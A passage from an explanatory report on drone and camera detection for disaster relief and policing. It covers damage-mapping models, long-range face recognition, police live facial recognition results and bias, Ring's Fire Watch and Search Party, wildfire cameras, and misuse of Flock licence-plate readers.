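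Eberle believes the drone there shortened the search by days, but nobody can know how long a search on foot would have taken. Few controlled comparisons exist. *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care*, a systematic review, found three studies in which groups with drones reached a victim sooner and covered more ground than groups using ground transport. *UAV‐assisted real‐time evidence detection in outdoor crime scene investigations* timed a drone and a field team looking for 80 objects on plots of different sizes. The drone found 79 objects and the team found 70. The team was about 11 per cent faster on plots up to 30 by 45 metres, and the drone was about 12 per cent faster on plots of 30 by 55 metres or more. Objects on small plots are much easier to find than a hiker on a mountain.

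Drones have a clearer advantage when the location is already known. *Drones providing live video to dispatch centers during time-critical incidents* covers 45 emergency alerts. The drone took a median of 4 minutes 24 seconds to arrive after dispatch, compared with 8 minutes 50 seconds for the first ground unit in the 27 cases with a recorded time. The dispatcher gets a picture sooner, but a patient may still have to wait for the ambulance. None of these comparisons counted lives saved. A German Red Cross worker interviewed for the American Red Cross' *Benefits and costs of drone use for disaster response* described sending drones over meadows and dogs into the forest, which suggests that drones work better as an addition to ground teams than as a replacement.

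### Classifying damaged buildings

After a hurricane, responders need to know which streets to go to first. Damage software helps by rating how badly each building is damaged. xBD, one of the most widely used collections of training images, uses four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. It contains more than 850,000 labelled building outlines from 19 disasters, with satellite pictures from before and after each. A typical model compares the two pictures, assigns a class to each pixel, and combines the pixels inside a building's outline into one label.

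The damage classes are not sharply defined. The guidelines of the European Union's Copernicus programme, for example, include a "possibly damaged" class. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that this class describes the analyst's uncertainty rather than the state of the building. They also note that experts still make most rapid damage maps by eye.

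Models trained on past disasters often do worse on a new one. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) tested seven existing models on images with damaged buildings pasted into intact surroundings, and they found only 1 to 6 per cent of those buildings. The models relied too much on the state of the neighbourhood. An added module raised the share to between 13 and 39 per cent, but a single wrecked house on an otherwise intact street remains easy to miss. In *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026), a model trained on images from Joplin, Missouri, needed further training on labelled images taken after Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, where roofs and terraces look different.

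*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft gets around this problem by training a new model for each disaster. An analyst outlines some damaged and intact buildings on the new image, and the model learns from these examples and labels the rest. One round takes an hour or two. The table gives the paper's reported results. Precision is the share of buildings marked as damaged that are actually damaged.

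| Disaster and place | Images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, March 2023 | Satellite | 80% | 86% |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, Hawaii, August 2023 | Satellite | 99% | 96% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, October 2025 | Satellite | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica, October 2025 | Satellite | 86% | 71% |
| Hurricane Melissa, St. Elizabeth, Jamaica, October 2025 | Aircraft | 76% | 91% |
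| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | Satellite | 97% | 79% |

Only the Rolling Fork figures come from checks on the ground. The others measure agreement with a person looking at the same kind of image, so missing a wrecked interior under an intact roof does not count as an error. Ground checks can give much lower figures. When outside researchers compared Microsoft's map of the 2023 Turkey earthquake with the actual state of health facilities, the map had correctly classified only 43 per cent of the damaged ones, but 94 per cent of the undamaged ones.

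Cloud further lowers the share of damaged buildings that a map finds. In Black River it hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings. If damage was as common under the cloud as elsewhere, the map found about 39 per cent of all damaged buildings, compared with 96 per cent of those not hidden by cloud. HASTE marks the hidden buildings as unknown, so a relief worker can tell an unseen house from an intact one, whereas an empty frame on a night search could mean either that nobody is there or that the camera missed them.

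Drones can fly below the cloud and record finer detail than satellites, at 2 to 5 centimetres per pixel compared with 30 to 50. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) used 21,716 labelled buildings from drone images of ten disasters to train and test damage-assessment models. They kept four of the disasters out of training to test how well the models worked on new ones. The best of eight models had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall, and gives every damage class equal weight. After hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024, this model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and people checked all of its output before emergency managers received it.

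Transferring the images took much longer than analysing them. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, report a delay of about a day each time, mostly because of poor connections in the field. To save time, one crew sent a reduced copy of its images, at about 25 centimetres per pixel. The researchers judged the model's results on that copy invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full images, 83 per cent of the labels were different. Satellite images don't have to be sent from the field. After the Lahaina fire, Microsoft's team could download them at 9 a.m. and delivered its map by 1 p.m.

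Copernicus's human experts also produce maps within a few hours, so the software helps mainly when a city has too many buildings for them to assess or several disasters strike at once. Users may not examine its errors closely. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster workers to use their system, the trainees asked only one question about how well the model had performed in tests. They were more interested in whether the results would fit the formats they already used.

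### What relief detection does not need

None of these systems needs to identify anyone. The software in the Snowy Mountains only had to mark where a person might be, and a damage map needs a building's location and damage class, perhaps with a street address for the crew. The detectors work from shape, colour or heat. A drone that sends only small crops of its images to the ground also leaves out most bystanders.

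Finding people and damage after a disaster rarely requires stored records either. HASTE can work from a single picture taken after the disaster. Developers do keep images from past disasters to train their models, but they label the buildings, not the residents. The Monviso search is a partial exception, because the team used clues from Ivaldo's phone to choose which face of the mountain to photograph. Those records concerned one missing man, and the searchers needed them for one operation.

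The detector's output, a box around a person, can also be the starting point for face matching, with no change to the detector itself.

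## Identifying a person, and what mistakes cost

A rescue detector only has to tell people from rocks and bushes. Identification software has to tell one person from everybody else.

### From a box to a name

The Western Australian Police Force scanned faces in public places for five months in 2026, and its document *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes the steps. A camera picks out a face, and software turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. The software compares this template with those of people on an alert list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, officers get an alert and decide whether to speak to the person.

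Finding the face in an image is ordinary detection, which rescue drones already do. Developers train a detector to ignore the differences between people, so that it marks both a tall man in a coat and a child in a T-shirt. They train the program that makes templates to tell people apart, so that two photographs of one person give similar numbers and photographs of two people give different ones.

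The stored templates of known people are called a gallery, and the operator must be given access to the photographs used to make them. British police can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on their search software. A volunteer rescue team has no comparable collection.

Software can also make templates from the way a person walks (gait recognition) or from their build and clothing. A clothing template can link sightings by two cameras on the same afternoon, but it can't supply a name, and it stops working when the person changes clothes.

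None of this has to happen in flight, because police can search the drone's recordings later. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes these later searches as the more immediate risk, because local bans on facial recognition may not cover drone footage unless they are broadly worded.

### Recognition from aircraft and at long range

Face recognition that works well on the ground has done very badly on images taken from the air. Nguyen and colleagues cite VGGFace, a system from the mid-2010s that was right 99 per cent of the time on a standard set of ground photographs. On drone footage of 58 people, it was right 17 per cent of the time when they cooperated and 5 per cent when they did not. Careful cropping of the faces later raised accuracy on this footage to 61 and 46 per cent respectively.

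In 2021 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began a programme called BRIAR to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air or from steep angles. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system from one of the two teams left in the programme's third phase.

FarSight uses one detector to find bodies and faces and a second, from the same YOLO family as the rescue detectors, to check the result, because the first sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. It then follows each person from frame to frame and tries to undo the blur that turbulence causes in the face. This repair helps only a little, and such software can invent features the real face lacks. Finally, FarSight makes separate templates for face, gait and body shape and combines their scores, giving more weight to whichever is clearest.

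Liu and colleagues tested it on video of 424 people, filmed from long distances or elevated angles, including from drones. The BRIAR recordings were filmed from up to 1,000 metres away and at altitudes of up to 400 metres. Each gallery held about 880 people, including many decoys who did not appear in the test videos. The table separates clips in which the head was visible and at least 20 pixels tall from clips in which the face was hidden or too small to use.

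| What the system used | Right person among the top 20 candidates: face visible / not visible | Listed people missed, at 1% false matches: face visible / not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 80% / 43% | 57% / 83% |
| Gait | 93% / 91% | 76% / 78% |
| Body shape | 83% / 79% | 83% / 87% |
| All three | 96% / 91% | 45% / 69% |

The middle column covers the case where an investigator knows the person is in the gallery and is willing to look through 20 candidates. In the right-hand column, the software also has to reject strangers, and the threshold allows a false match for one stranger in a hundred. Gait produces very good shortlists even without a face, but at that threshold it misses three out of four people who are in the gallery. Long-range recognition is therefore much better developed for helping an investigator search a pool of suspects than for scanning passers-by.

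The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also tested FarSight in 2025, using one frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. FarSight missed 32 per cent of listed people at the same rate of false matches, while two commercial products and the other BRIAR team's system missed between 53 and 66 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that these photographs were sharp and resembled police mugshots. Police and passport offices hold similar photographs. The quality of the photographs probably explains why FarSight did better here than in Liu and colleagues' own test.

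### When to act on a match

A match is a guess, and whether to act on it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the match is right. Acting on a wrong match costs *C*_false, and ignoring a right one costs *C*_miss. If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, because the match is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

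(1 − *p*) × *C*_false < *p* × *C*_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

In a mountain search, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a crew would accept 1,000 wasted looks to save one person. *C*_miss is then 1,000 times *C*_false, and the crew should look whenever *p* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Few crews could use a threshold that low, because each detour uses battery that they need for unsearched ground. This justifies raising *C*_false somewhat, but an object rated 35 per cent likely to be human would still be far above the threshold.

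If a police force thinks that stopping an innocent person is as bad as letting a wanted shoplifter walk past, officers should make the stop only when the match is more likely right than wrong. If the suspect is wanted for rape, the force may consider a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, and a 10 per cent chance that the match is right is enough. An arrest harms an innocent person much more than questioning does. If a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a miss, officers need to be 90 per cent sure before arresting someone.

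Officers can therefore have good reason to approach someone on a weak match but not to arrest them. A conversation or an identity card gives them new evidence, and they should apply the rule again with the new *p*.

The rule does not specify who sets the costs. A rescue crew loses its own flying time to false alarms. But when police choose a threshold, most of the harm from a false match falls on a stranger who had no part in the choice, so the police can easily set *C*_false too low.

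### Rare faces in large crowds

A similarity score is not the same thing as *p*, which also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a system matches 90 per cent of listed people and raises one false alert per 10,000 faces. At a station, it scans 100,000 passers-by, five of whom are on a police list. On average, it will find 4.5 of the five and raise about 10 false alerts, so an alert has a 31 per cent chance of being right. Under the costs assumed above, that is enough to justify questioning someone flagged as wanted for rape, but not stopping someone over shoplifting.

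If relief workers use the system to look for one missing child among 200 people in a shelter, they can expect 0.9 true matches and 0.02 false ones, so a match is right about 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that the child is in the shelter. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, the figure falls to about 82 per cent, which is still much better than at the station. The real false alert rate would probably be lower, because people are less likely to resemble one face by chance than to resemble someone on a long police list.

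FarSight's 2025 results are far from good enough for the station. With one stranger in a hundred falsely matched and 32 per cent of targets missed, the system would find about three of the five wanted people and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. In the shelter, roughly one match in four would be right. Relief workers could deal with that by checking two or three faces, but police could not sensibly stop a thousand people.

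### Results from police cameras

Campaigners have used the same arithmetic against police. IT Brief Australia reports that Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, assumed a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent and calculated 100 false alarms among 100,000 people. Police have measured far lower rates on the street, at least with fixed or van-mounted cameras close to the people they scan.

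| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 300,000 | 962 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 | 122 |
| London rail police trial, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | About 500,000 | None directly from the system |

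The London figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and, for the railways, Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). In the Western Australian trial, only 9 of 292 alerts were wrong, so 97 per cent were right, compared with 31 per cent in the station example. This is partly because listed people were at least four times as common in the Western Australian crowds, but the strict threshold made a bigger difference. At one false alert per 10,000 faces, the trial would have produced about 138 false alerts instead of 9.

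According to South West Londoner, 87.5 per cent of the London police's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56 per cent in 2025, because the police set a stricter threshold or their software improved. The warning that most live alerts will be wrong is therefore out of date for these forces, but it would apply to a force that lowered its threshold to catch more people or used the technology from a distant drone.

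A strict threshold also lowers recall, but these totals do not show by how much because they leave out wanted people who walked past without causing an alert. A low error rate does not guarantee results either. The rail trial had the lowest rate of false alerts in the table, but it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. Even a perfect matcher will find very few people if almost nobody on the list passes the camera.

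### Arrests, crime and the people scanned

Police argue that the cameras help them find people much faster. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, and one person arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been at large since October 2015. By 2026, the force had made more than 2,100 arrests using the cameras, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The Met also says that 85 per cent of Londoners support the technology.

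The force then tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one arrest per 2,700 people, against one per 11,300 face scans in Western Australia. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same months a year earlier. Crime can fall for many other reasons, so a comparison with a similar area without cameras would be stronger evidence.

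How successful the technology looks also depends partly on who is on the police list. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, objected that most of the people London's cameras flagged were not wanted. That is a different complaint from a false match, since police lists include people under court-imposed conditions as well as fugitives. In Western Australia, 146 of the people police spoke to after alerts were registered sex offenders. Checking on them may be useful, but an alert can correctly identify someone who has done nothing new. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) points out that the police totals also don't make clear how many arrests followed directly from alerts.

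Ten of the people the Western Australian cameras picked out were welfare cases, and the alert list could include missing people. A police force can therefore use the same van for disaster relief by changing the list.

Live scanning has features of both targeted search and mass monitoring. Police look for particular people, at a set place and for a limited time, and both forces say they immediately delete the data of anyone who does not match. But to find those people, they have to make a template of every passer-by's face. Western Australia's information commissioner, whom police did not formally consult on the trial, said that even holding the data very briefly "is still a collection".

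### Errors that fall unequally

According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases is a small sample, and the result depends partly on who walked past. But even if four in ten of the people scanned were black, chance would produce eight or more black people among the ten only about once in 80 times. The Met says independent tests show consistent performance across demographic groups. It also says officers stopped only six of the ten, spoke to each for under five minutes, and arrested none of them.

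The evidence of bias is much stronger for searches after an event, when investigators compare a picture from a shop camera or a phone with the 19 million custody photographs. British police make about 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office and found that it returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the database. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly returned someone in 5.5 per cent of searches for black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people.

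Police knew of a way to reduce these errors. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed successfully to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An investigator notices a lost lead when the software returns nothing, but a wrong name on the list harms someone else. The Home Office has since bought and tested a replacement, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

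The main safeguard is that trained staff compare the pictures by eye, and then an investigator looks for other evidence. The second check is more useful. The 19 million photographs may well include a stranger who closely resembles the suspect, and the software is designed to find the closest resemblance. Staff who compare the two faces will often see the same resemblance, so their agreement adds little evidence. An alibi or a phone record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the person looks.

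Some investigators skipped that second check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the national police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces. The APCC, which represents the commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said in December 2025 that there was no evidence the software's bias had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design".

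McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating a list of candidate faces as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

An officer who meets the person face to face does not always correct the mistake either. Live cameras in London wrongly matched Shaun Thompson in early 2024, before the period covered by the Met's ten false alerts. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents. Those documents should have cut *p* to almost zero, so under the cost rule the officers should have ended the stop then.

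Better software and better-trained officers could prevent many of these errors, but some critics would still object. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, objects in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that police use live facial recognition without clear legal authority and that it disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. On that view, fewer errors can even make matters worse, because a more accurate system is better at identifying who attended a protest.

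## Camera networks for fires, missing people and vehicle tracking

A van that scans faces covers one street for an afternoon, while a network of fixed cameras covers many streets at once. When the cameras are connected, an investigator can check them all in one search instead of asking each owner for the recording, and can look back through stored footage. A single camera at a petrol station can show that a car passed at 8:10, but twenty cameras feeding one database can show where the car came from, where it went next and whether it makes the same trip every morning.

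### Home cameras that look for smoke and lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, offers two features that run on the same outdoor cameras at customers' homes. Fire Watch looks for smoke and Search Party looks for lost dogs.

Watch Duty (2026), a non-profit that tracks and reports wildfires, announced Fire Watch with Ring on January 6, a year after the Los Angeles fires. Ring also gave Watch Duty $1 million. When Watch Duty learns of a fire, it sends the location to Ring, which sets a search area and alerts customers inside it. Their outdoor cameras then start looking for smoke and flames. Owners can also let a camera send occasional still pictures to Watch Duty, which may publish them with a location. Ring warns in its guide to the feature, *Fire Watch*, that this is "not an early alert system", because somebody has to report the fire first.

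When a customer reports a lost dog in the Ring app, Search Party's software scans the saved footage of nearby cameras for a match, according to GeekWire. If it finds one, Ring notifies the camera's owner, who decides whether to send the clip to the dog's owner.

| | Fire Watch | Search Party |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Watch Duty reports a fire | A customer reports a lost dog |
| Analysis | Software looks for smoke or flames in video from paying subscribers' outdoor cameras | Software looks for one particular dog in saved footage |
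| Who gets an alert | Everyone in the search area, and any owner whose camera picks up smoke | The owner of the camera with the possible match |
| Who decides to share | The camera's owner; the pictures may become public | The camera's owner; the clip goes to the dog's owner |
| Expiry | The end of the emergency | A few hours, unless renewed |
| Default setting | On | On |

Fire Watch only detects smoke, whereas Search Party has to identify one particular dog. Both are targeted searches, since a report starts them and they expire. But both are on by default, so customers who have never opened the settings still take part.

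### The backlash over Search Party

Ring's Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 showed its Search Party feature using cameras across a neighbourhood to help find a lost dog. Many viewers found it sinister and asked whether the cameras could find people the same way. Days later, Ring and Flock Safety, a large supplier of licence-plate readers, dropped a plan to work together. Associated Press' *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that the plan would have let police request video from Ring owners through Flock. Ring said the work would take more time and money than it had expected. Both companies said the link never went live and that Flock never received any Ring video.

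Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, but the anger over it spread to Flock. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at least 30 cities had cancelled Flock contracts since the start of 2025. The advertisement can't explain all of those cancellations, because the count includes a year in which nobody had seen it.

The critics focus mainly on a second Ring feature, Familiar Faces, which matches visitors' faces against a list saved by the camera's owner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Ring could easily combine face matching with neighbourhood searches. It also cites Ring's record, including a 2023 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over employees' access to customers' private video.

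Ring replies that it did not design Search Party to process human biometrics, and that police can't obtain Search Party footage through its request service. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, told GeekWire that customers fully control their data. He later told Gioino that people had misunderstood the feature, and that if a neighbour chooses not to share a clip, "your privacy is totally fine".

Siminoff's answer covers camera owners but not the people who walk past, who have no setting to change. The critics are probably right about the technology, because a search for a person would follow the same steps with a different matching program, and doorbell cameras film faces from much closer than a drone does. Whether Ring would ever offer such a search is speculation. The benefit so far is real but small. Amazon says Search Party reunites more than one dog a day with its owner, but does not say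 how many searches fail.

### Cameras built to watch for wildfires

Wildfire camera networks can detect fires that nobody has reported. One of the largest is ALERTCalifornia, which the University of California San Diego runs with more than 1,000 cameras, many of them on mountaintops. In 2023 the state fire agency, Cal Fire, began using software that searches the images for smoke and alerts staff to possible fires, which they then check. That July the software flagged a fire that had started at about 3 a.m. in the Cleveland National Forest, and crews put it out within 45 minutes.

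A success like this doesn't show how many alerts were wrong. Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2022) measured both speed and errors in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, an early test on pictures from fixed cameras in Southern California. Their software took about three minutes on average to detect a new fire. It flagged about 76 per cent of the pictures that contained smoke, and about 90 per cent of its flags were right.

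Those figures come from a collection in which about half the pictures contained smoke. They imply that the software wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the pictures without smoke. On a network of 1,000 cameras that each take a picture every minute, that rate would produce about 90 false alarms a minute, because almost every picture on an ordinary day is smokeless. Even one false alarm per 100,000 pictures would mean 14 a day. An operator can reduce false alarms to that level by raising the alert threshold or waiting until several pictures in a row look like smoke, but either choice delays the alert or misses small fires. Fog, low cloud and dust from farm vehicles increase false alarms.

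Fire Watch avoids most of this difficulty by operating only after a fire is reported. Smoke is far more common near a known fire than on an average street, so the same detector's alerts are much more likely to be right there. However, this means Fire Watch can only help people follow a fire, not discover one.

### How licence-plate readers work

Software in a licence-plate reader turns the photograph of each plate into text and adds the time and place. The system stores this record in a database whether or not the plate matches a hotlist.

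Checking a hotlist is a targeted search, and in principle the system could discard every other plate immediately. Keeping those plates in a database allows mass monitoring, because it records the movements of drivers whom nobody suspects. Officers can search Flock's database without a plate number. They can look for a white minivan with bumper stickers, or use a feature called Convoy to find vehicles that travel together.

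Flock's license-plate camera network has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and records 20 billion plates a month, according to the Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Police need no warrant to search it. Each agency chooses whether to share its records, and many do, so an officer in a small town can search cameras in other states. In one case, a Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), kept by the Institute for Justice, a US civil-liberties law firm, records that the deputy did so at the request of the woman's abusive partner.

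Agencies do not always know who can see their data. Santa Cruz, California, had eight Flock cameras, and state law restricts sharing their records outside the state. Gioino reports that Flock told the city that agencies elsewhere in the country had been able to search those records through its system. Flock changed the system, but the council voted to end the contract. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident learned through a public records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and the city covered its cameras.

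### Missing people

Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, have published one of the clearest counts of missing people found with the help of license plate readers. *License Plate Reader Technology Helps Locate 50 Missing Persons Since November 2022* (2025) lists 19 people in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The fiftieth was a driver whose plate set off an alert in a patrol car at 5:20 one December morning. An officer stopped the car and notified the family. This targeted search had an obvious benefit and needed only a hotlist and a camera in the right place.

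Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the company's technology helped find about 10,000 missing people in 2025. The company surveyed nearly 700 police agencies and projected their results to all its customers by two methods, which gave 9,900 and 11,900. Resampling the agencies gave a range of 8,000 to 19,600. That range accounts for chance variation in which agencies answered, but not for the possibility that satisfied customers were more likely to answer or gave the cameras too much credit. Flock Safety's *1,000 Missing Persons Reunited* (2025), published a few months into 2025, put the total for all years up to then at just over 1,000.

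The two Flock figures may measure different things, since the earlier one could include only cases that the company had heard about. Fairfax County has about 1.15 million residents, so its 18 people in 2025 come to roughly 16 per million. At that rate the national total would be about 5,300 a year, about half of Flock's estimate, and Flock's cameras cover only part of the country. Fairfax may be unusually strict about what it counts, but 10,000 still looks high.

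Neither count includes failed searches or people whom police would have found anyway. *3,466 Searches, Zero Hits*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a site that campaigns against the cameras, describes an alert for a missing Wisconsin teenager. Police in 23 states searched Flock more than 2,000 times for the wrong plate. Two months later a woman recognised the girl at a truck stop in Nebraska and called the police.

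### Solved crimes

Flock also estimates that its technology plays a part in one in five cases its customers solve. It based the figure on 307 agencies' estimates of their own success, weighted by the number of crimes each had solved. An officer who looked up a plate during an investigation may count the case even if a witness or a fingerprint solved it. An earlier company study had claimed that Flock was instrumental in solving 10 per cent of reported US crime. Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the two academics who oversaw that study, told 404 Media in *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he "would have done things much differently".

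The best evidence comes from two criminologists and former police officers, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. In a 2026 working paper, which they summarise in City Journal, they compared 216 agencies that installed fixed readers with about 1,800 that had none. Because the agencies started at different times, the researchers could separate the cameras' effect from national trends. Vehicle theft fell by about 11 per cent in the first year, with no similar fall in other property crime. One would expect this pattern if the cameras deterred car thieves or led police to them. Flock Safety says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research or shape it.

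The other results are weaker. The share of vehicle thefts that police solved rose by about 16 per cent, but the rise began before the cameras went live, perhaps because departments bought them as part of a wider push against car theft. Even if the cameras caused the whole rise, an increase of that size would take the 2023 national rate from 8.2 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they found the ones they did recover about six hours sooner.

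Two earlier randomised trials, both more than a decade old and both using readers on patrol cars, found no fall in vehicle theft. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* cites a 2019 study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, which found more solved thefts and robberies where there were more cameras, but the gain was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, argue that results depend heavily on how a department uses a technology, so an average effect can't settle whether it is worth the money. On present evidence, fixed readers probably reduce car theft modestly, and nobody has shown a similar effect on other crime.

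### Wrong stops

A plate reader can also lead police to the wrong person. Reason Foundation cites at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of plate-reader errors. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of them. Most of the rest resulted from human mistakes, such as typing the wrong plate into a hotlist. The Institute for Justice (2026) found in an earlier count of 27 cases that officers in nearly two-thirds had pointed guns at the people in the car before they noticed the mistake.

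A correct plate reading can still lead police to suspect the wrong person. In September 2025 a Flock camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck at about the time a thief took a parcel from a neighbour's house. The recording showed only that her truck was in town, as many other vehicles were, but an officer issued her a summons and declined to look at dashcam and doorbell video showing she wasn't involved. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the police dropped the case.

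### Immigration hotlists

A hotlist used to find missing drivers can also include the plates of people the government wants to deport. Many agencies load lists from the FBI's national crime database, with headings such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person". In June 2026, EFF reported that one heading, "Immigration Violator", contains only records entered by ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Some of these records are based on warrants that ICE agents issue without a judge.

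If a local agency switches on the immigration list in a menu, its officers get an alert whenever a camera reads one of the listed plates. ICE gets no alert, according to Flock, but the officers can call ICE or stop the car themselves. EFF requested records from agencies across the country, and of the first 13 to answer, some had the list switched on and others had it off. Police in Sparks, Nevada, used it although their own public page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. An agency that bought cameras to find stolen cars and missing people can therefore use them for immigration enforcement without installing anything.

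Officers have also searched the stored records on behalf of ICE. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed records from Danville, Illinois, that included immigration-related searches by police around the country. Reason magazine reports more than 4,000 such searches between June 2024 and early May 2025. The New York campaign group S.T.O.P. found searches in that state where officers had entered "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as the reason, for drivers not suspected of a crime.

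EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms or slurs for Romani people in searches of the Flock network, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, did so while using the Convoy feature.

The Border Patrol has gone further and looked for suspicious travel patterns without starting from a suspect. It monitored the journeys of millions of Americans through plate readers and asked local police to stop some of the drivers, according to an Associated Press investigation summarised in *Secret Border Patrol mass surveillance network revealed* (Bullock, 2025). This is mass monitoring in the strict sense, because the agency examines everybody's journeys to find suspects.

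### Officers who tracked partners

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities have accused of or charged with unauthorised use of plate readers. Investigators said 26 of them were tracking wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners or women they hoped to meet. More than 26 may have done so, because authorities did not name a target in some of the other cases. Forty-six of the 50 cases involved Flock's system.

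In Braselton, Georgia, the police chief used Flock, a network of license plate cameras, to look up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Bakely searched her home for hidden cameras and asked a mechanic to check her car for trackers before the chief admitted that he was using Flock. A judge denied her request for a restraining order for lack of evidence. State agents later arrested the chief on stalking charges, and he died before trial.

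According to the Institute for Justice, prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse another officer of looking up his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. Officers usually type in a reason for each search, but it can be meaningless. One officer in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly entered "la la la la" and nobody noticed.

David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, told the Post that the cases are "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of US officers. Flock has about 140,000 active users, so 46 cases is about one case per 3,000 users. But that counts only the officers who were caught, mostly because a victim complained. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it reviewed.

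A 2013 audit suggests that systematic checks can find widespread misuse. Mourtgos and Adams note that Minnesota's legislative auditor examined a state law-enforcement database with 11,000 users and found that more than half had made searches that appeared to be misuse. That is a much looser test than a criminal charge, and a driving-licence record reveals less about someone than a month of their movements does. The true rate of plate-reader misuse is probably well above one in 3,000, but nobody has measured it.

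Flock argues that its search logs help departments catch misuse, and they sometimes do. In 2026 the company added an optional feature that scans the logs for suspicious patterns. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged signs of misconduct. By August, only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on.

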